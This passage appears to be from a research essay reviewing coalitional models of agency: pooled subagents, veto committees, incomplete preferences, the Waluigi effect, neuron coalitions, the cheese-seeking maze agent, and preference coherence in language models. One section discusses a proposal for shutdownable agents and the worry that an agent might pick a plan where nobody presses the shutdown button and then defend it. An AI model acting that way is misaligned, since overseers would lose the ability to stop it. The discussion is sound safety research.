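| Linear pool, equal weights | 15% | 15% | 69.9% | −1.471 |

Under the logarithmic pool, A's welfare rises from −0.618 to −0.533, and by symmetry so does B's. Each part gives almost no probability to the other's alternative, so the pool shifts toward water, which both already favored. Lee and colleagues prove that groups like this exist for any number of members, provided there are at least three outcomes.

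The linear pool makes both parts worse off here because it is equivalent to letting B decide half the time. More generally, a linear pool can't make one member better off without making another worse off. Averaging different distributions produces one that is more spread out than its members are on average, and this measure of welfare rewards concentration.

With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool fails too. If a part gives tea a probability of *x*, and the pool gives it *p*, the part's gain simplifies to

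(*p* − *x*) × log(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

The pooled probability always lies between those of the two parts. Suppose one part gives tea 60% and the other 90%. The equally weighted pool gives tea about 79%, so the first part gains 0.075 and the second loses 0.25. If the parts favor different drinks, both lose.

Mutual benefit is possible with three outcomes but not guaranteed. In the earlier drinks example, where water looked like a successful compromise between tea and coffee, each part's welfare falls from −0.75 to −1.56 by this measure. Lee and colleagues prove that some groups are incompatible in this way whatever positive weights their members have. Their proof uses agents that are each nearly certain of a different outcome.

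### Splitting and copying members

Ngo, one of the theory's three authors, wants an account of agency that applies equally to a whole agent, its subagents and their subagents. The theory partly achieves this. Replacing a member with identical copies that split its weight leaves the pool unchanged, and each copy gains as much as the original member did. Replacing it with different subagents also leaves the pool unchanged, as long as pooling them gives the original member.

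However, a coalition can benefit a member while hurting one of that member's own subagents. Part A could itself be an equal pool of two subagents, one that gives coffee a probability of 0.001% and another that gives it about 9%. Part A still gains from joining B, but the first subagent's welfare falls from −0.611 to −0.640 because the coalition chooses coffee, which that subagent nearly rules out, 2.4% of the time.

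A member that gains from a coalition will still gain if its distribution changes slightly, because welfare varies continuously with the probabilities. Likewise, if a distribution can be split into members that all gain, so can every distribution close enough to it. But making several slightly different copies of an agent doesn't generally create such a coalition. If pooling the copies gives back the original distribution, their gains approximately cancel out, so they can't all benefit.

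Under the theory, any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents, even if some of them are fixed in advance. So, as with sums of logits, we can't tell from the output alone which parts a model contains.

### Is log-probability a part's welfare?

The theorems about benefit depend on measuring how good an outcome is for a part by the log-probability the part assigns to it. Lee and colleagues justify this by pointing out that language models learn by raising the log-probability of their training text. But training adjusts a model's probabilities to fit a fixed text, while the welfare measure compares different outcomes using a part's fixed probabilities. A forecaster paid for accurate predictions has a reason to forecast rain when rain is likely, but that doesn't make rain good for the forecaster in any other sense.

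Another problem in the drinks example is that part A could do better alone than by joining B. If A squared its own probabilities and rescaled them to sum to one, it would choose tea 16% of the time and water 84%. Its expected welfare would be −0.490, higher than the −0.533 it gets in the coalition. Always choosing water would raise it to −0.358. A benefits from the coalition only because the coalition puts more probability on water, which A already favors. In one of the paper's proofs, the partner that benefits an agent is just a copy of that agent with more sharply peaked probabilities.

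It is then unclear why part A, acting alone, ever chooses tea. If A's probabilities describe uncertainty or a habit of varying its choices, their logarithms need not describe its preferences. The theorems are still mathematically true, but using them to show that real parts benefit from a coalition would require separate evidence of what those parts prefer.

### Helpful and antagonistic personas

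Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, a reported tendency for training a model to behave well to make the opposite behavior easier to elicit. They call the helpful persona Luigi, after the Nintendo character, and its antagonistic counterpart Waluigi. In their model, a small change in the weights of the personas changes the log-probability of an outcome by approximately

Σ change in weight of persona *i* × how far persona *i* favors the outcome, summed over all personas.

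Suppose training raises the helpful persona's weight by 0.10, but the model's overall behavior can shift toward that persona no more than a 0.02 increase would shift it. Changes in other personas' weights must then offset the remaining 0.08. If the antagonistic persona is the exact opposite of the helpful one, and no persona resembling the helpful one loses weight, the antagonistic persona's weight must rise by at least 0.08.

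The conclusion follows quite directly from requiring behavior to stay nearly the same. Developers who train a model to be helpful usually want its behavior to change, and if they allow a large enough change, nothing has to offset it. The offset could also come from other friendly personas losing weight. Because the weights must sum to one, some persona has to lose weight if both Luigi and Waluigi gain it. In the special case the paper highlights, Waluigi is the only antagonist and none of the others loses weight, so the conditions can't all hold. Letting a neutral persona lose weight would repair the argument.

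A further theorem concerns two strategies developers might use against the antagonist, both of which change the model by the same small amount. It shows that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone. This is a mathematical result about small changes and isn't backed by an experiment on a trained model. Lee and colleagues caution that the personas are names for components of the probability model, which need not correspond to identifiable circuits. Developers would first have to find such a component and then check that bringing it out was safe.

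### Hedonic neurons

In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) looked for coalitions of neurons in three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which they had fine-tuned to score documents against search queries. One task was to judge a document's relevance, and the other two were to calculate simple statistics about how the query's words appeared in it. Fine-tuning changed only the MLPs in layers 7 to 14, by making small additions to their weights. They "removed" a neuron by undoing the additions to its weights.

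Their main measure of how well two neurons work together is synergy, the interaction from the removal test averaged over many inputs. They estimated it from gradients to save time. They applied the model's scoring step immediately after the layer under study, so the measure covers what neurons do within that layer and excludes any processing by later layers.

They then set up a hedonic game in which a neuron's utility from a group is its average synergy with its three best partners there. An algorithm sampled 800,000 candidate groups of two to ten neurons and divided each layer into coalitions. It guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that no more than 10% of groups sampled in the same way would be better off breaking away.

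The models depended more on the coalitions than on groups formed by two standard clustering methods, which group neurons with similar activity. The table gives the results for relevance. Ranking quality runs from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how well a simple formula using each group's activity could explain variation in the target on unfamiliar data.

| Groups of neurons | Fall in ranking quality when one group is removed | Variation explained |
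|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01–0.02 | 12% |
| Standard clustering | 0.03–0.04 | 21% |
| Hedonic, by synergy | 0.14–0.17 | 47% |

The researchers had selected these neurons for their joint effect on a score, so some advantage in the removal test is unsurprising. But they also formed coalitions with a measure that involved no removal and favored neurons that were active together but wrote different information to the residual stream. Removing one of those coalitions lowered ranking quality by 0.09 to 0.10, still well above the drop for groups found by clustering. The estimate of synergy is larger for more active neurons, so some coalitions might just collect the most influential ones. Comparing the coalitions with groups of neurons that each matter a lot individually would help test this.

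It is also unclear what kind of cooperation the measure detects. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret positive synergy as a sign that two neurons produce information neither could produce alone. But in the earlier comparison of logic gates, the interaction was negative when both parts were necessary and positive when either was enough. Unless the sign in the published formula is a mistake, the method therefore favors neurons that can substitute for each other over neurons that are both necessary.

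Typically, 60 to 75% of coalitions had no clear counterpart in the next layer, many of the rest split up, and almost none merged. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because it follows only connections between neighboring layers, although all later layers can use a layer's output. They also consider only pairs of neurons, leave out attention heads and assign each neuron to a single coalition.

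None of this requires a neuron to prefer anything. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that neurons are "not literally rational" and appeal to a kind of selection, in which training preserves neurons that reduce the loss together. That could explain why useful groups exist, but the preferences assigned to neurons come from the utility formula, so replacing the formula changes which coalitions are stable without changing the network.

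Even the stability comes largely from the design of the game, in which the researchers assume that a player judges a group by the best partners in it and, if two groups tie, prefers the smaller one. If Ann judged flats by her single best flatmate, she would rank sharing with both Ben and Cat just below sharing with Ben alone, and above sharing with Cat alone. If Ben and Cat judged flats the same way, all three could live together. Ann would happily leave with Ben, but Ben would rather stay with Cat. This assumption about preferences removes the cycle, and the same kind of assumption ensures that the algorithm can find stable coalitions of neurons.

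### Markets, auctions and votes

Richard Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is about agents whose parts have preferences and act on them. It predicts how these parts would organize themselves if they could bargain over a procedure for making decisions instead of over each decision separately. Agreeing on a procedure would be useful because nobody can list every situation in advance. Two people who agree that one cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece can use the same procedure for cakes they have never seen.

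Ngo approaches the problem from two directions. He first considers several expected utility maximizers that want a procedure each can follow honestly without losing out. He then asks how to change a single active inference agent so that its subagents can't gain by manipulating the process. He hypothesizes that both approaches lead to much the same design, which uses a different mechanism for each kind of disagreement.

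Subagents can bet on what will happen in the world through a prediction market, whose prices serve as the agent's beliefs. They can specialize in whatever they predict well and profit from correcting inconsistencies. A common alternative is to average the subagents' predictions, weighted by confidence, but a subagent could then gain influence by misstating its confidence.

Subagents bid for control over actions in an auction. A subagent can profit from predicting one step of a plan correctly, but to carry out the plan it needs control over all the steps, which the auction gives to the winner. As with bounded rational inductive agents, a winner that bid too much would take a loss.

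Subagents use a random ballot, the method Ngo favors for values, to vote on how to evaluate plans. The result serves as the agent's goals.

On a free evening, for example, the market might give rain a probability of 80%, the vote might favor company over work, and the auction might then give control to a subagent with a plan for dinner nearby. Ngo describes the proposal as vague and tentative. No proof yet connects his two directions. There are arguments for why each mechanism might resist manipulation, but not for why bargaining subagents would choose this combination.

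A commenter objected that building an agent out of subagents is an unnecessary restriction. They argued that an ordinary agent, without subagents, could choose which other agents to listen to, including hypothetical ones, and act as their coalition would want. Ngo replied that one could equally call companies unnecessary, since individuals could sign separate contracts with each other, but that companies are still a useful unit of analysis because a single staff policy can govern thousands of relationships and become something people fight over. The commenter answered that companies may be useful, but that this doesn't justify defining individuals as companies.

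The objection refutes any claim that coalition-like behavior requires subagents. Ngo's reply shows only that describing an agent as a coalition could be convenient. The two designs could still behave differently when listening to one party harms the others. Suppose the part that favors rest keeps blocking a profitable plan. An agent that merely chooses whom to listen to can start ignoring that part, whereas in Ngo's design the part keeps its vote even when the others would do better without it.

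## Whether a committee of values has stable preferences

A veto protects a part of an agent better than a vote does, because the other parts can't adopt a plan that leaves it worse off. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) uses committees with vetoes to describe agents that are consistent but don't maximize any utility function. Such a committee makes a change only if at least one member gains and none loses.

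Suppose the members are an agent's values for work and rest, and the agent has a free evening.

| | Work value | Rest value |
|---|---|---|
| Waste the evening | 0 | 0 |
| Write the report | 3 | 1 |
| Have an early night | 1 | 3 |

The agent starts by wasting the evening. If it thinks of the report first, both values gain and it starts writing. When it later thinks of an early night, work vetoes the change because it would lose 2. If the early night had come to mind first, the agent would have gone to bed and rest would have vetoed the report, so the result depends on which option the agent thinks of first.

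These preferences are incomplete because the committee neither ranks the report against the early night nor treats them as equally good. A fourth option, writing the report on the sofa, is worth 3 to work and 2 to rest. The committee prefers it to writing at the desk but still doesn't rank it against the early night. If unranked options were equally good, the early night would have the same utility as both ways of writing the report, so those two would have the same utility as each other. But the committee prefers the sofa, so no single utility function can represent its preferences.

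However, nobody can profit by leading this agent through a cycle of changes. If someone charges a small fee for each change, the committee pays only when no value is worse off after the fee. Returning to its starting point would leave the agent with the same evening and less money, so some step must have made a value worse off, and that value would have vetoed it. The three values that voted by majority on a free evening can be exploited this way, because they would pay to switch from the report to the early night, then to dinner, and then back to the report.

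Wentworth argues that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. A finite set of options requires only a finite number of members, and here it requires two. This number describes the agent's choices but not how the agent makes them, because a single rule listing the acceptable changes would produce the same behavior without any members.

Wentworth extends the idea to preferences that depend on history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. He treats "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as different states that the person can't switch between. This removes the apparent inconsistency, but it faces the same objection as adding history to the outcomes for Garrabrant's couple.

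### Trading vetoes away

Wentworth later changed his mind, after another AI researcher, Nate Soares, persuaded him that committees with vetoes waste opportunities. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs their conversation. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the new argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

Suppose the agent will receive one of two offers, each with a probability of 50%. One would be worth +3 to work and −1 to rest, and the other −1 to work and +3 to rest. With vetoes, the agent refuses both, and each value gets 0. If the values agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects

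0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.

Both values do better when neither has a veto. The committee then chooses like a single agent that adds the two utilities with equal weights, as Harsanyi's theorem would suggest. Showing that both benefit doesn't require a common scale, because each value's results are compared only with its own results under the vetoes.

The agreement is less attractive to one of the values when the offer that hurts it is much more likely. If the offer that favors work has a probability of 90%, accepting both offers gives work 2.6 on average and rest −0.6, so rest would refuse the agreement. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize. The values could draw lots in advance, with a 1/9 chance of accepting the offer that favors work, and always accept the other. Each offer then leads to a change 10% of the time, and each value expects to gain 0.2. Whatever the draw, the agent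 acts on some weighted sum of the two values, and in eight cases out of nine that sum gives work a weight below a quarter.

Lorell and Wentworth give the example of sharing a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Lorell likes anchovy best and Wentworth likes it least. Wentworth therefore vetoes exchanging a mushroom pizza for anchovy, and Lorell vetoes exchanging anchovy for pepperoni. If they each give up their veto with a suitable probability, they can get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, while getting anchovy just as often as before.

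The same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the agent has a reason to complete them. If no such trio exists, the options fall into groups. The agent doesn't rank the options within a group against each other, but it prefers everything in one group to everything in the next. Assigning higher numbers to the preferred groups gives a utility function.

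This argument holds only if the parties can foresee which offers are likely, can commit themselves in advance, and prefer the gamble to keeping their vetoes. The gains from the agreement must also outweigh the effort of reaching it.

### Planning without a complete ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the argument that an agent must have a utility function to avoid missing opportunities. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examined theorems that others had cited as proof that an agent must either maximize expected utility or choose plans that are worse by its own standards, and found that none of them states this. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, assumes that the agent can rank every pair of gambles.

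In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a veto applied one step at a time. Suppose an agent that values work and rest is writing at its desk and can switch to an early night, and from there to writing on the sofa. Work vetoes the first switch, so the agent never reaches the sofa, although neither value ranks the sofa below the desk.

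Thornley proposes a rule that compares whole sequences. The agent rules out any sequence if another available one is at least as good for every value and better for at least one, then picks arbitrarily among the rest. It would rule out staying at the desk because it could reach the sofa. It might then stop at the early night or go on to the sofa, since the rule leaves those two options unranked.

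An agent that picks arbitrarily risks ending up with something worse than it started with, which vetoes prevent. It might switch from the sofa to an early night and then to the desk, although the desk is worse than the sofa. Under Thornley's rule, the agent never settles for something worse than an option it has already turned down, so it has to remember those options as well as look ahead.

Wentworth replied that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which offers it will get, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain future offer as a gamble and apply the same rule. He added that missing an offer it didn't foresee at all is like not buying a lottery ticket that would have won, and gives the agent no reason to change its preferences.

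Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley with proofs. It builds on a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which eliminates every option that is worse than another, then any option that is exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen applies this rule to plans and adds that an agent may not choose a plan that was worse than another available plan at an earlier point. He proves that such an agent avoids sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty, and it never has to choose against its preferences.

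That is enough to refute the claim that only a utility maximizer can avoid waste, but not the narrower claim that parties with vetoes would gain by trading them. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that a designer, evolution or training could complete a short-sighted agent's preferences. Thornley accepts that this could happen but points out that it doesn't always help. Suppose that half the time the agent can reach the sofa only by first choosing an early night, and half the time it can reach an even longer night only by first choosing the desk. An agent designed always to choose the desk would miss the sofa, and one designed always to choose the early night would miss the longer night, so either would miss a gain half the time.

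### Does a plan complete the preferences?

Petersen also asks whether an agent that follows his rule would gradually come to act as if it could rank everything. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule is walking toward the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it might walk toward the water if given the same choice again.

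Options the agent had never considered can narrow its choices, but only up to a point. Suppose the agent can rank all ways of writing the report against each other and all lengths of sleep against each other, but can't rank any way of writing the report against any length of sleep. Petersen proves that at least one option from each group stays open, however many choices the agent faces.

Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences. He is right about a single run, since an agent that picked the report arbitrarily may pursue it as steadily as one that prefers reports. Petersen is right about repeated choices, though, because we could predict them from a fixed preference but not from an arbitrary pick.

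The difference matters for a proposal to make AI systems easier to switch off. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. He proves that, under further conditions, such an agent would maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for a longer or shorter time. Wentworth worries that an agent with incomplete preferences might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and then defend that plan. Petersen replies that Thornley's further conditions are meant to prevent this, not arbitrary choice alone. This design involves no committee, so a single agent can have incomplete preferences on purpose.

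### Promises, gambles and costs

Values that want to trade their vetoes need a binding agreement as well as foresight, because when the offer worth +3 to work and −1 to rest arrives, rest would do better by vetoing it. Ngo has yet to explain this kind of agreement. Gains and losses are also harder to balance when a change is irreversible. One commenter gives the example of two people on a desert island and a boat that can save only one of them. Whoever stays behind can't be compensated later, so the bargaining may break down.

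The agreement also replaces a certain result with a gamble. If each value has a utility function, ranking the gamble is easy. But a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine whether an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1 is worth taking, and an agent with incomplete preferences may not be able to rank the gamble either.

Thornley describes someone who cares about love and money and gives each a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A career in accounting scores 0 for love and 10 for money, and one in music scores 10 for love and 0 for money. Suppose this person can choose between accounting and a gamble with a 90% chance of music and a 10% chance of a slightly better-paid accounting career, which scores 11 for money.

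| | Accounting | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Love 0.6, money 0.4 | 4 | 5.84 |
| Love 0.4, money 0.6 | 6 | 4.26 |

The two are unranked because each wins under one set of weights. A commenter argued that the person should still take the gamble, since it never leads to anything worse than plain accounting and sometimes leads to something better. Thornley replied that this principle creates cyclic preferences. It would rank music above a coin toss between slightly worse-paid music and better-paid accounting, and that toss above plain accounting. It would then rank plain accounting above a second toss, between worse-paid accounting and better-paid music, and that second toss above music.

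A weaker principle is easier to defend. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that an agent must prefer a gamble that offers better chances of the outcomes it prefers, even if the agent can't rank the results in every possible case. The balanced pizza deal seems to meet this standard, since it only moves some probability from mushroom to pepperoni. The principle therefore supports the deal over vetoes, but not over Thornley's rule for planning, which can capture such gains without the deal.

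Finally, the burden of making an agreement may outweigh its benefit. With evenly matched offers, each value gains 1, but in the lopsided case each gains only 0.2, which a small burden would outweigh. Commenters point out that the parties may dislike making deals, and that private information can prevent worthwhile trades even when making contracts imposes no burden.

### Shards and the drift of preferences

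Pope and Turner's formula multiplies bids by activations and gives each plan one total in a given context, so the ranking of plans in that context is complete. Their account doesn't give shards vetoes. A shard would have something like a veto only if it bid against a plan so strongly that the other shards could never outweigh it.

Such a set of shards can do worse than the veto committee when the context changes. Take the person who resolves at breakfast to avoid sweets but buys them in the afternoon. Every morning, a shop could charge them a small fee to swap a sweets voucher for a fruit voucher, then charge another to swap it back when the sweets are in sight. If only the voucher matters to the person, they lose two fees a day. A committee with vetoes would refuse the first swap, because the value that favors sweets would keep its veto even while the sweets were out of sight.

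The shards would only partly meet the conditions for trading vetoes. In the sweets aisle example, only the planning shards show foresight, and they don't offer the sweets-shard a deal. The theory doesn't specify how a shard bids on a gamble, so it is unclear whether a shard would accept a likely loss now for a better average outcome. Agreements might take little effort to make inside one brain or network, but the shards may be unable to make them at all.

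Training could still produce a single ranking without agreement among the shards, much as it removes the baby's dithering in Pope and Turner's account. But training need not leave every shard better off. If reward depended only on the work value, training would favor accepting the offer that gives work 3 and refusing the reverse. Work would then average 1.5 and rest −0.5, less than rest would get with its veto. Training could therefore give an agent one consistent goal by leaving some of its values worse off, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's contract requires both values to gain.

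Shards as the theory describes them are more likely to drift than to form a stable coalition or merge by contract, because nothing in the theory keeps their relative strength fixed. Thornley concedes that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no reason to keep them incomplete, since filling a gap with a preference need not lead to any choice it now objects to. A commenter suggested that his rule would itself fill the gaps one decision at a time. Thornley replied that the agent would first have to face a wide enough range of choices, which might take very long or never happen.

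## Behavior that would reveal several values rather than one

Someone who pays every morning to swap a sweets voucher for a fruit voucher, then pays to swap it back, can't be maximizing one fixed utility function over vouchers. A fixed utility function gives each option one number, so the agent's choices have to be transitive. If it picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C. Adding an option that the agent doesn't pick also can't change its choice among the others.

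Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider an observer who knows what an agent would pick from every possible menu. A single ranking explains all these choices exactly when removing options the agent didn't pick from a menu never changes its pick. An agent that picks A over B, B over C and C over A violates this condition, because whichever option it picks from all three, removing one of the others changes its pick.

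In one example, a restaurant customer orders chicken when the menu lists only steak and chicken, but steak when it also lists frog's legs. No single ranking can explain both choices, because it would have to put chicken both above and below steak. Two rankings can explain them if one applies when frog's legs are on the menu and the other applies when they aren't.

An agent can have several values without violating the condition. Each option gets a single score if the agent adds up its values with fixed weights, or if it uses Nash's rule, which multiplies the values' gains over a fixed disagreement point. Its choices between outcomes that are certain then look like those of an agent with one goal.

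A small difference in an agent's decision rule can affect whether its behavior reveals two values. Suppose an agent picks the plan that gets the most work done, but switches to the most restful plan if its first pick would leave fewer than 3 units of rest.

| | Work | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Short report | 6 | 5 |
| Early night | 1 | 9 |
| Working all night | 9 | 1 |

Between the first two plans, the agent picks the short report. If it can also work all night, that plan achieves the most work but allows too little rest, so the agent switches to the early night. Adding an option it doesn't take has changed its choice. Suppose instead that the agent switches only if the most productive plan achieves less than 3 units of work. Kalai and colleagues show that a single ranking always explains this kind of rule. Here, the ranking puts every plan with at least 3 units of work first, ordered by work,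 and all the others below, ordered by rest.

### Enough rankings explain anything

If an agent may switch to a different ranking for each menu, N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choices from N options. Let *b* be an option that the agent doesn't pick from the full menu. For each of the N − 1 other options, one ranking puts that option first and *b* second. When the agent picks an option other than *b*, the ranking that starts with that option explains the choice. When the agent picks *b*, the menu must be missing at least one other option, and the ranking that starts with the missing option explains the choice.

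With ten options, nine rankings could therefore explain even an agent that picked at random from each menu. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as the number of options N grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain approaches zero. So when there are many options, the claim that an agent switches between two or three rankings is very informative, unlike the almost empty claim that it has "many values".

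The number of rankings needed to explain an agent's choices also depends on how the agent is assumed to combine them. Suppose a voter always picks the candidate in the middle of the available political range. If the voter uses one ranking at a time, explaining these choices among 100 candidates takes between 41 and 91 rankings. Kalai and colleagues suggest a better explanation, in which the voter balances two opposed considerations in every choice. Assuming that an agent uses only one ranking at a time can therefore make two values look like dozens.

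Other rules for combining values face a similar limit. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies agents that combine several utility functions in a way that depends on the available options. Under an additional assumption about scale, five utility functions for each "mistake" (roughly, each departure from a single ranking) are almost always enough to account for the agent's choices. Anyone who explains behavior by several values therefore has to limit the number of values or specify the rule for combining them before looking at the choices.

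### Adding an option nobody wants

de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, do both. In their model, a person has two inner selves, each with its own ranking, and the selves bargain over which option to take.

A simplified version of the model multiplies an option's gains on two values, measured from a disagreement point, as in Nash's rule. The disagreement point is the worst available rating on each value, so it can change with the menu. Option *x* rates 8 on one value and 2 on the other, and option *y* rates 2 and 8. The table shows the effect of adding a third option that is either worse than *x* on both values (7 and 1) or more extreme than *x* (10 and 0).

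| Available options | Disagreement point | Product for *x* | Product for *y* | Product for the third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* | 2 and 2 | 6 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 6 = 0 | |
| *x*, *y* and (7, 1) | 2 and 1 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 0 × 7 = 0 | 5 × 0 = 0 |
| *x*, *y* and (10, 0) | 2 and 0 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 0 × 8 = 0 | 8 × 0 = 0 |

At first *x* and *y* tie. Either addition makes *x* win, although the ratings of *x* and *y* haven't changed. Under an equally weighted sum, *x* and *y* both score 10 whatever else is available, so they still tie.

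The attraction effect and the compromise effect are both common in people. Suppose two flats cost the same, but one is closer to work and the other has better schools nearby. People in experiments typically split about evenly between two such options. In the attraction effect, experimenters add a third option that is worse than one of the two in every respect but better than the other in some respect, and most people then pick the one that beats it in every respect. In the compromise effect, they add an extreme option, and people become more likely to pick the option that now lies in the middle.

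De Clippel and Eliaz's own rule, known as fallback bargaining, uses only rankings. Each self gives an option one point for every available option it ranks lower, and the person picks the option for which the lower of its two scores is highest. When (7, 1) is available, *x* scores 2 and 1, *y* scores 0 and 2, and the new option scores 1 and 0, so the person picks *x*. The rule can also be described as a process in which each self first accepts only its favorite, then also its second choice, its third and so on, until both accept the same option.

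Fallback bargaining isn't the only rule that produces the attraction effect. Adding each option's two scores, as in a Borda count, gives *x* 3 points, *y* 2 and the inferior option 1, so *x* also wins. The compromise effect separates the two rules, because with (10, 0) on the menu every option totals 2 points, while fallback bargaining still picks *x*. Researchers would therefore need to test both kinds of added option.

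Together, the two effects would show only that the agent's scores depend on the menu, not that the agent contains two bargaining parties. De Clippel and Eliaz mention a version in which the selves take turns proposing options and striking out those they reject, but a single procedure could also calculate the scores directly. Variance voting involved no bargaining, yet its choice in the trolley problem changed when a "doomsday" action became available.

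### Ordinary reasons for inconsistent choices

An agent with one goal can violate both conditions if its choices are noisy, but the added-option test can allow for this. Suppose the agent's utilities vary randomly from one choice to the next but don't depend on the menu. Whenever *x* ranks first among three options, it also ranks first among any two that include it. Adding an option can therefore reduce how often the agent chooses *x*, but never increase it. The same limit applies to a random ballot between values with fixed rankings. If the agent chooses *x* half the time when *y* is the only alternative, and 70% of the time once the inferior option is added, neither this kind of noise nor a random ballot can explain the increase.

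Changing needs are another possibility. An animal that picks water, then food, then water again may only have stopped being thirsty for a while. Researchers can rule this out more easily in an artificial agent, because they can restart it from the same saved state for every choice.

Uncertainty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kalai and colleagues cite Amartya Sen's explanation of the restaurant example, that the menu gives diners information, since a chef who offers frog's legs may also know how to cook a steak. De Clippel and Eliaz mention a model by Emir Kamenica in which rational but poorly informed shoppers can show the attraction and compromise effects, although people also show these effects in experiments without a seller. Researchers could reduce this problem by adding options at random and making sure the agent has learned that the additions are random.

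Finally, a single goal can depend on which options are available. Sen describes a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. This is consistent if the guest wants as much cake as possible without seeming greedy, though it would look inconsistent if only size mattered, because removing the largest slice changes which one the guest takes. One could describe this as a single goal or two values, and the choices alone would not settle which is right. A goal that may refer to anything about the menu can explain as much as an unlimited number of rankings, so it needs limits as well. To compare the two accounts fairly, one would give them the same number of adjustable quantities and test which better predicts choices from new menus.

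### Cheese, corners and distance

The maze-solving mouse is an early example of a trained agent with two apparent pulls, one toward cheese and one toward the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. They also made a top-right vector by comparing a maze with a version in which a path led further into the top-right corner. Adding that vector made the mouse more likely to head for that corner. Doing both at once produced both effects, and the researchers were surprised that the two changes didn't interfere.

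This is weaker evidence for two separate values than it looks, because each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it avoid the corner. If the vectors controlled how strongly the network valued each goal, both directions should work. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, and it worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. The vector therefore seems to affect whether the network detects cheese in a particular place, more than how much it values cheese.

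An agent that wanted only cheese would ignore the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds a similar maze task, defines the best policy as following any shortest path to the cheese. The original mouse doesn't do this. But an agent with a single utility function that assigns 10 to the cheese and 4 to the corner, as in the earlier example, would also go to the corner if it didn't detect any cheese. The experiments with the vectors don't distinguish this agent from one with two values.

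The mouse's sensitivity to straight-line distance is better evidence of several values, because an agent that maximized one utility function would normally care only about the number of steps. However, straight-line distance and the number of steps are strongly correlated (0.89). Leaving out straight-line distance made Mini and colleagues' predictions only 0.7 percentage points less accurate, and they are more cautious about its influence than about the influence of the number of steps. They also checked 13 networks trained with cheese in corner regions of different sizes. In nine of them, a longer straight-line distance made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. It made no difference in three and had the opposite effect in one.

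The distance from the cheese to the corner had a more consistent effect. In all 13 networks, the mouse was less likely to go for cheese that was further from the corner. A competing pull toward the corner could explain this, but so could uncertainty, since training may have led the main network to treat cheese outside the top-right region as a less reliable sign of reward.

An added-option test could place a second piece of cheese further along the same path as the first. A run ends when the mouse reaches any cheese, so the second piece offers nothing extra. If the mouse has fixed utilities, it should go for the first piece no more often than before. Shard theory would suggest that seeing more cheese strengthens a cheese-related value, in which case the mouse should go for the first piece more often. But the network might respond oddly to two pieces because it was trained with only one.

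### Do larger language models have more coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a single utility function in 23 language models. They used 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked the models which of two they would prefer. Each question appeared in both orders. The researchers then fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome:

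P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ of *x* − μ of *y*) / √(σ² of *x* + σ² of *y*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y*, and each variance is 0.5, the formula predicts that the model picks *x* 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were random. Larger models also gave gambles values closer to the average utility of their outcomes.

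These results support an account with one goal, which predicts few cycles, but an agent that adds several values with fixed weights would have no cycles either. Majority voting among values might also produce very few. If three equally strong values rank three outcomes independently, a majority vote produces a cycle 5.6% of the time, and values that mostly agree would produce fewer. The results are therefore evidence against frequent, unresolved conflict between values, but they don't show how many values a model has. The questions also offered only two options at a time, so they couldn't reveal an attraction or compromise effect.

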